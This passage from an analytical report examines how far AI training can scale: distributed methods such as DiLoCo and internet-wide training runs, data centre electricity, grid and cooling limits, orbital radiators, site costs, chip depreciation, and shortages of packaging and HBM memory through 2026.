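2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
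4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and updates θ. Every site continues from the new θ.

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones, which produces a much better model.

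Workers that exchange updates once every H steps, instead of at every step, communicate H times less. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that eight workers matched fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

Between exchanges, however, the copies of the model diverge. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect on loss with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the change relative to ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

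| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more copies of the model increases the loss, but by less in larger models. In tests on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two copies did better than ordinary training, as Charles and colleagues had predicted from smaller models.

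Using eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters raised the loss by 1.1%, about as much as cutting the compute by a fifth would. This estimate is based on the step from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters, which took 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss by only 5.4%.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a larger penalty, equivalent to a 1.5-fold reduction in compute when going from one copy to eight. Its baseline is DiLoCo with a single copy, which does slightly better than ordinary training. Extending this trend to 10,000 copies gives a sixfold penalty, but that extrapolates far beyond eight copies and ignores that the penalty shrinks with model size.

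By the same rule, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute with DiLoCo. A company that can afford petabit links would lose much less by synchronising at every step.

Later versions spread the communication out. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's researchers divided the model into 24 parts and exchanged one part per step in the background. They simulated the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps while keeping the chips calculating 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s, and the new method needed 3.3 Gb/s. Sending each value in four bits instead of 16 reduced this to 0.84 Gb/s and raised the loss by only 0.09%, but using two bits raised the loss by 32%.

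The researchers conclude that the new method matches ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Their results support this for text, where average scores differ by less than one percentage point in either direction. On image tasks, the new method scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes. More data may close that gap, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored higher with the new method on both text and images.

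### What companies have disclosed

Google has also tried this method over long distances. Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In their technical paper, the researchers put the speed-up at about 10 to 20 times and call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because they did not try to get more bandwidth for the conventional run. It is fairer to compare the run with training in a single data centre, which was about as fast.

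In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. This model is much closer in size to a leading model, though a test does not have to last months like a full training run.

Disclosures about commercial models are less specific. Google used data parallelism to split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby data centre buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the chips needed 20 to 200 MW, which a single large site could now supply. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google also trained the first Gemini in several data centres, but it is unclear how many or how far apart. Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. They show a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska that spans about 100 km, a distance light covers in half a millisecond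 through optical fibre.

Microsoft has said it wants to connect its large AI data centres so that it can train models across regions. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. That is over 20 times the budget for Epoch AI's ring, though the fibre may well carry other traffic. None of these accounts describes a leading model trained across sites thousands of kilometres apart.

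### Training over the ordinary internet

Households can typically upload about 60 megabits a second (Mb/s). Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed, exchanging data at every step, would take about 5,000 years. Projects that train models over the internet therefore exchange data rarely, compress it, or divide the model between participants.

The table lists four of the largest runs, with compute calculated by the rule of six.

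| Run | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14, with eight H100s each |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | n/a |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs |

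*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these, which used about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system checked the contributions and rewarded useful ones. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes. Each change sent took two bits for its value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 1/146 of what sending every change in 32 bits would take. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to later updates, which helps explain how two-bit values could work here when they failed in Google's test.

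The exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time training, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. But Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, which are too slow for a 70-second exchange. At those speeds, uploading one update of about 2 GB would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast. In that case, participants needed much faster connections than most households have.

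Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 scored higher, at 84.3% to 80.6%. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, so a large training run over the internet does not guarantee a capable model.

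According to *Agora* (2026), the developers of Pluralis-8B instead divided the model itself between participants, so none of them ever held all the weights. People can therefore take part using consumer GPUs whose memory is too small for the whole model. The approach also suits larger models better, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data that passes between participants but quadruples the arithmetic. Over the 40-day run, the whole network did about as much useful work as 19 H100s at 40% utilisation.

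Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because separate nodes can generate the model's attempts at a task independently. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights.

### Could internet training catch up?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at the scale of leading models was probably feasible over the internet, but that internet training projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power to do it this decade. The largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

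Epoch AI looked at other networks of volunteers and small owners to judge whether such growth could last. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI project would need a comparable source of income.

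From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It puts the Covenant network's useful speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and says a leading data centre is 300 times faster. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a speed of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make the data centre about 4,000 times faster. The lower speed also fits the growth estimate better, since Folding@home's peak was about 35 times that speed.

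The runs published since then have not kept up the 20-fold pace. Covenant-72B falls within the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI had already given for the largest internet runs, and Pluralis-8B falls below it.

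## Can the electricity be supplied and the heat removed?

### Where the power goes

AI chips use less than half of the electricity that their data centre needs. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPUs account for about 40% of the power when a leading site runs at its peak. The calculation starts with one watt for the GPU and adds the equipment around it, mostly according to Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. The whole server needs 1.53 W, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and network links. Switches between servers and management computers multiply this by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply multiply it by another 1.4:

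1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 W

The GPU's share is 1 ÷ 2.44, or 41%. The rest of the server takes about 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and power losses 29%.

The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment (IT power). PUE is usually averaged over a year, but Epoch AI uses the value at full load, which determines how large a supply the site needs. For the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2, which would raise the GPUs' share to 48%. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives 50% to 60% for data centres of this kind. Her figure is for energy used over time, and cooling needs less than its peak power for most of the year, which may explain the difference.

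A site with 1,000 MW of IT power therefore needs a supply of 1,200 to 1,400 MW. Announcements often don't make clear whether their figure is for IT power or total supply.

### How much power AI uses

Running every AI chip that the five largest makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data centre. Actual consumption is lower because large sites draw, on average, 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. That would mean 18 to 24 GW. Some of the chips were also probably not yet in use.

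By late November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 GW of IT power and needed 20.4 GW in total. Colossus 2 was the largest. New Carlisle had overtaken it in October, but Epoch AI then raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 to 1,246 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 would need about 1.7 GW in total.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites therefore grew by about 43% a year (3.3/2.3 ≈ 1.43), close to the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips. The agreement may be partly luck, since Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew by a factor of anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 a year when it varied the data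 within their margins of error.

The type of chip also makes a large difference. The table divides Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
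| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Huawei would need about two and a half times as much power as xAI for the same computing capacity. These ratios of power to computing capacity mostly reflect the chip makers' specifications, because Epoch AI often calculates a site's capacity from its power. They don't measure how well each company uses its chips.

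Computing capacity may not keep growing so much faster than power. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is hardly more efficient than the B200. If efficiency stalls, a site with twice the computing capacity will need twice the power.

### How much one run might need in 2030

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, forecast the power that the largest training runs would need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple relationship:

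growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

A longer run spreads the same work over more time, so it needs less power at any moment. In the past, compute grew by a factor of 4 a year, run length by 1.26 and efficiency by 1.4. With these rates, the formula gives power growth of 2.27 times a year, compared with the measured 2.2.

For the years to 2030, the forecast keeps compute growing 4.2 times a year. Run length grows by only 10% to 20% a year, because the largest runs already last more than 100 days and developers want to use new methods quickly. Efficiency improves by 33% a year, midway between two historical estimates, or by 52% if the switch to 8-bit training doubles it once. These assumptions give the following range:

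low: 4.2 ÷ (1.2 × 1.52) = 2.3 times a year

high: 4.2 ÷ (1.1 × 1.33) = 2.9 times a year

The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW. EPRI expects them to reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028, and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The low end of Epoch AI's range corresponds to the historical growth rate of 2.2 times a year. Starting from 125 MW, growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year for four and a half years gives 4.3 to 15 GW, which roughly matches that range.

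The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. At fivefold growth, Epoch AI's more recent estimate, the same calculation gives 12 to 32 GW. EPRI points out that the inputs also affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. Developers might also use more efficient chips to train larger models, which could mean no power is saved. The forecast also doesn't establish whether anyone could supply this much electricity.

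So far the largest sites have grown faster than the forecast required. The forecast implies about 380 to 570 MW for the largest run in November 2026, and Colossus 2 has three to four and a half times that much. Both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle could already power the run that EPRI expects in 2028. These comparisons use the power of a whole site, and it is unclear whether anyone has used a whole site for one run.

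Sites planned for 2028 fall short of the recent trend. If the single-site record kept doubling every ten months from 946 MW in August 2026, it would reach about 4 GW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW. However, Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, and according to its *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A bigger site could still open in 2028, but its builders would have to start almost immediately.

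Total demand will be much larger than any single run's, because several companies train models and they also need power to run experiments and serve users. EPRI thinks AI data centres in the United States could need more than 50 GW by 2030. It put their capacity in August 2025 at 5 GW. That looks low beside the later estimate of 30 GW worldwide, since about half of the world's AI capacity is probably in the US. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, extends the trend to 100 GW for the US by the end of the decade. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

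### Is electricity the bottleneck?

Many energy analysts think the grid will limit AI growth. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity.

One problem is getting a grid connection. Before a grid operator connects a large customer, it checks whether the lines and power plants could serve that customer at peak demand. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that planners assume everything will draw power at once, which leads to expensive upgrades and long delays. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* also argues that delivering power matters far more than the choice between gas, nuclear and solar. But some places are short of generating capacity too. In 2025 PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future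 capacity to meet the demand it projected.

The equipment is also scarce. *The Great Power Up*, by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, and that gas turbines and gas engines are even harder to get. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* mentions a backlog of several years for gas turbines, slow permits and a shortage of workers. According to *Out of Thin Air*, an AI policy article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, these shortages are unlikely to end completely in the next few years.

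Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky presents much of the case. US electricity generation has not grown for decades, but neither has demand, and prices after inflation have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so flat supply doesn't prove that the country can't build more. Electricity also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can outbid other customers for power or build its own plant. xAI did this in Memphis, using gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days.

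A site that generates its own power from gas doesn't need to wait for a grid connection, but it still has to wait for turbines. It also needs spare generators, because an isolated site can't draw on the grid if one fails. Diesel generators can help only in emergencies. In the US, a plant that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and diesel generators supplying a gigawatt could reach that limit within hours. Gas turbines also pollute. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's site after the company installed turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls. Cases like this give residents good reason to oppose later projects.

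Solar panels are quicker to install than most power plants, but they produce nothing at night. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a site that needs 1 GW around the clock needs 4 GW of panels and about 15 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through the evening, night and early morning. That is about four times the 4 gigawatt-hours held by a 1 GW battery that discharges in four hours, and cloudy days would require more. For now, solar mainly reduces the amount of gas a site burns.

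Flexible demand could free the most capacity. Grids have enough plants to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, timing the cuts to peak demand. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025) gives a range of 76 to 126 GW for customers that can pause for a few hours at a time. Both estimates exceed the 50 GW that EPRI expects American AI data centres to need by 2030.

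A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. A training run could save a checkpoint and pause, losing far less time than large runs already lose to failures. But the 76 GW is spread across the country, and much of it may not be available where companies want to build. Customers also need a reason to take part. CSIS notes that American electricity markets can pay producers to cut their output when there is too much power, but have no comparable system for large consumers when there is too little.

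Developers seem to be planning for slow grid connections. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. The largest are multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose owners intend to run their own power plants without a grid connection. This supports the complaint about the grid and suggests that companies think they can get around it, although building a power plant is much harder than announcing one.

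### The test of 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI published dates by which it expected individual sites to reach a certain computing capacity. The table compares some of these dates with its estimates from October and November, most of which come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

| Site | Expected H100-equivalents | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.48 million in late November |
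| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 by 31 October | 293,000 on 31 October |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 in late November |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | under 769,000 in late November |

Three sites met or exceeded expectations and three were late, New Carlisle by four months. Epoch AI's dates for leading sites are accurate only to within about three months, so New Carlisle's delay may be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI gives no reasons for the delays, which could be due to a shortage of power, chips or builders.

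Stargate Abilene is the clearest success. In August 2025 EPRI reported that OpenAI planned a 1.2 GW data centre there by 2026. Only 0.3 GW was operating by April 2026, but on 1 November the site reached its full planned size of 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW for the whole facility. Five American sites, including Abilene, added nearly 600 MW of IT power between 19 October and 5 November.

An earlier forecast was also fairly accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicted the first gigawatt-scale site for early 2026. From late March, New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 910 MW of IT power, or about 1.1 GW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. Its IT power alone did not pass one gigawatt until October.

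The outlook for computing capacity in late 2027 has worsened. In June, Epoch AI expected two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record for computing capacity back to its trend after a year with little growth. In October, it lowered its figure for the planned size of Cedar Rapids from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Electricity prices suggest that supply is tight in some regions. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's inflated demand forecasts instead. They point to Texas, where data centre demand has also grown but prices depend less on forecasts and rose much less.

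Power shortages seem to raise costs and cause delays for the leading developers, but not to stop their growth. In 2026 the largest sites kept growing, and the delays lasted months. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has begun and they have a good chance of completion. Its data leave out projects that never obtained a connection or a turbine, so they probably understate the problem for other developers. Going from about 15 GW of AI capacity in the US to 50 or 100 GW would also take far more turbines and transformers than the sites of 2026 did.

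### When thousands of chips stop at once

Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment, and a training run can change its demand in a fraction of a second. Its GPUs all calculate at the same time and often wait for data at the same time. At a site that draws 1 GW, the GPUs account for about 410 MW. If they used 30% of their full power while waiting, demand would fall by nearly 290 MW. With 20-second training steps, as in Meta's largest test, that could happen three times a minute. A failure that stops the whole run would have a similar effect.

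Generators turn in step with the frequency of the grid, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. When demand suddenly drops, the surplus power makes them spin faster. The frequency initially rises at a rate of

f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × P)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the drop in demand and P the capacity of all running generators. H is the time for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full output, typically about five seconds. On a grid with 60 GW of running generators, a drop of 290 MW raises the frequency by 0.03 Hz a second, which the power plants can easily correct. If the site relies on its own 1 GW plant, the frequency rises by 1.7 Hz a second. Safety systems could start disconnecting generators within a few seconds. Companies that build their own plants to avoid grid delays therefore face a harder problem with power swings.

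Batteries or capacitors can absorb the swings. Supplying 290 MW for ten seconds takes only 0.8 megawatt-hours, about what ten electric cars can hold. The electronics are the expensive part, since they must handle the full 290 MW. GPUs can also perform useless calculations while they wait, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. Software can limit how quickly the GPUs change their power use, though this slowed recovery from failures in Meta's largest test.

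Training methods that let groups of chips work separately should reduce the swings, because the groups would rarely all pause together. Serving users causes fewer such problems because requests arrive at different times.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 1 GW must release about 1 GW of heat. The liquid that cools the racks passes its heat to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the computing halls. Epoch AI describes two common ways to move heat from this water to the outside air. Both use a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat to a second water circuit that runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its hot coils and evaporates no water. Companies could also release warm water into a river,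 but this can harm wildlife, and the US regulates it.

Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a site that removed 1 GW this way would have to evaporate about 420 kg a second, or 13 billion litres a year. That is a fifth of the water that all US data centres used directly in 2023, but only about a ten-thousandth of what American agriculture uses. Such a site could seriously strain the water supply of a dry region while having little effect on the national supply.

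Air cooling saves the water, but carrying away 1 GW takes about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. The equipment for this takes up so much space that Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from satellite images of it.

Chillers also use a lot of electricity. One that moves four watts of heat for each watt of electricity adds 25% to the power the computers need, which accounts for much of a peak PUE of 1.4. Warmer cooling water can reduce the need for chillers. Nvidia's Rubin racks accept water at up to 45 °C, so they can release heat into 35 °C outside air without a chiller, and cooling needs power only for pumps and fans. Lowering the PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 could increase the computing equipment that a 1 GW supply supports from 714 MW to 833 MW, a 17% gain. The single-site power record grows by that much in about two months.

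Very large sites still need room for the heat to disperse. The Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres and releases up to 330 W per square metre, more than the land receives from the sun averaged over day and night. If the cooling equipment is too close together, it draws in its own hot exhaust. Spreading the equipment out takes more land and longer pipes, but a company can buy both, so heat is unlikely to limit a site before its power supply does.

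### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit could have almost constant sunlight for its solar panels and would need no grid connection. But there is no air or water to carry its heat away, so it would have to radiate all of it. A surface radiates emissivity (how well it radiates compared with a perfect emitter) × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴ watts per square metre. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, this is about 410 W.

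Releasing 1 GW would therefore take about 2.4 square kilometres of radiating surface, roughly two-thirds of the area of the whole Abilene site, and absorbed sunlight would increase that figure. Flat panels that radiate from both sides would need half the area. Rockets would have to carry all the panels into orbit, along with the pipes that bring heat to them. Hotter panels could be smaller, since radiation rises steeply with temperature, but then either the chips would have to run hotter too or heat pumps would have to raise the heat to the panels' temperature.

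## Can the money and the parts be found?

Electricity is a small part of what a large AI site costs. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of the New Carlisle site, which then needed about 1.1 GW in total, at $35 billion, or about $32 billion per GW. Spread evenly over five years, that is $6.4 billion a year for each gigawatt. A gigawatt used around the clock is 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, which at $60 per MWh costs about $0.5 billion, a twelfth of the yearly capital cost.

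Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by less than 8%. But if the chips are ready before the power is, each month of waiting wastes about $530 million, as much as a year of electricity costs. This helps explain why some developers build gas plants instead of waiting for cheaper power from the grid.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives a newer estimate of $39.3 billion for the site, which covers 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026. The estimate is about $38 billion per GW of IT power at every stage of construction, and Epoch AI's August estimate for Colossus 2 has the same ratio. So Epoch AI seems to multiply each site's power by a standard cost.

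The result is probably too high for New Carlisle. The first seven buildings hold nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI prices at $4,000 each in its data on chip sales. At that price, the chips account for about $2 billion of the estimated $15.1 billion cost of those buildings.

The standard cost fits a site with Nvidia chips better. The table gives a rough breakdown for 1 GW of IT power.

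| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $17 billion | 45% |
| Network, ordinary processors, storage and racks | $10 billion | 27% |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $11 billion | 28% |

The first row assumes Nvidia's B300, which costs about $42,000. Each B300 needs about 2.4 kW, including its share of the other computing equipment, so 1 GW supports about 410,000 of them. The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which lists five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic. The developers have raised $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per GW. The true cost is probably higher, because developers usually add their own money. The second row is what remains of the $38 billion after subtracting the other two rows.

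The network probably accounts for a few billion dollars of the second row. With three layers of switches, each GPU needs about six optical modules of 800 gigabits a second. If these cost $500 each, they add $1.2 billion, not counting the switches and network cards. The power equipment in the third row includes transformers, batteries and backup generators, but not a power plant. Epoch AI finds that a whole site typically needs 1.3 times the power of its IT equipment. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, one large enough to supply the whole site would add about $3.3 billion, or 9%.

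Other estimates are higher. Jensen Huang has said one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* describes a planned campus in West Virginia that will cost about $71 billion with its own power plant. Chips account for $47 billion of that, or two-thirds. Anthropic will reportedly rent 460 MW there for $45 billion over six years. That is about $16 billion a year per GW, or about 30 times the cost of the electricity.

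### How long the chips last

The result depends on how long the equipment stays in use. The table shows the yearly cost of a site that cost $32 billion per GW. The last column assumes that the building lasts 20 years and accounts for $9 billion of the total.

| Life of the computing equipment | Whole site replaced at the same time | Building kept for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.7 billion | $8.1 billion |
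| 5 years | $6.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 8 years | $4.0 billion | $3.3 billion |

None of these figures includes interest, and even the lowest is six times the cost of electricity. On a five-year loan of $32 billion with equal repayments, interest averages $1.1 billion a year at 5.75% and $1.7 billion at 8.5%, two of the rates that Anthropic's lenders charge. The difference between these two amounts is about the annual cost of the electricity.

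An old chip is worth running until a new one can do the same work for less than the old one's electricity costs. Suppose performance per dollar improves 37% a year and performance per watt improves 40%. After eight years, new equipment that matched an old 1 GW site would cost about $0.5 billion a year, including power. The old site's electricity alone costs about the same, so the limit is roughly eight years. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year instead, the limit falls to between six and seven years.

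Shortages change this calculation. An owner who can't get more power should replace chips earlier, because new chips do almost four times as much as four-year-old ones with the same electricity. If new chips are hard to get, old ones stay useful for longer.

Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that chips may lose their value faster than companies' accounts assume, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls 50- to 200-fold a year. But hardware improves by less than 50% a year, so most of that fall must come from better models and software and from lower prices. Better models and software also run on old chips, and make them obsolete only if demand doesn't grow as prices fall.

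Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks better software can make an H100 more valuable while supply is short, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. Contracts suggest that buyers expect several years of use. Anthropic has leased its TPUs for five years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI keeps its chips for several years because it mostly rents them on long contracts.

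### How fast spending has to grow

Better chips pay for part of the growth in compute, and higher spending has to cover the rest:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI has published two estimates of annual growth in performance per dollar. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* reports one of them, 37%. The other, which is weighted by spending, is 49%.

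| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending, at 37% | Growth in spending, at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 times | 3.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Largest single site | 3.3 times | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| All new AI chips | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

The last row uses the growth in chip supply since 2024. Supply had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Google's chips show no such pause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, more than the capacity of Colossus 2.

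Training runs can grow faster than chip supply only by using a larger share of the chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. A developer whose training run now uses a tenth of its chips would need all of them for a run a little over three years later. The developer can also take chips from others, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power does not go to the leading developers. Both sources of growth eventually run out, and training compute can then grow only as fast as chip supply.

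### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip needs processor dies, HBM and the packaging that joins them. TSMC makes nearly all the dies and does most of the packaging. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Packaging capacity ran short first. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), its method of packaging AI chips, from late 2024 to early 2025.

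TSMC does not publish this capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates. They put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. About 15 packages of Blackwell's size should fit on a wafer, so the latest estimate implies roughly a million packages a month. The expansion eased the shortage during 2025. In October 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said demand remained strong and promised enough capacity to meet it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

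Memory became the scarcest part in 2025. The same four companies used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of the year, partly because each new chip contains more of it. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% in two years.

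SK hynix, the largest supplier, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is hard to make and new factories take years to build (SK hynix, 2026). Its executives told investors in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). They also said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

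SK hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. "Sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. The signed contracts are with 14 large customers and cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers may also ask for more than they need while supply is short. But they pay deposits on these contracts, and some have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, so much of the demand is probably real.

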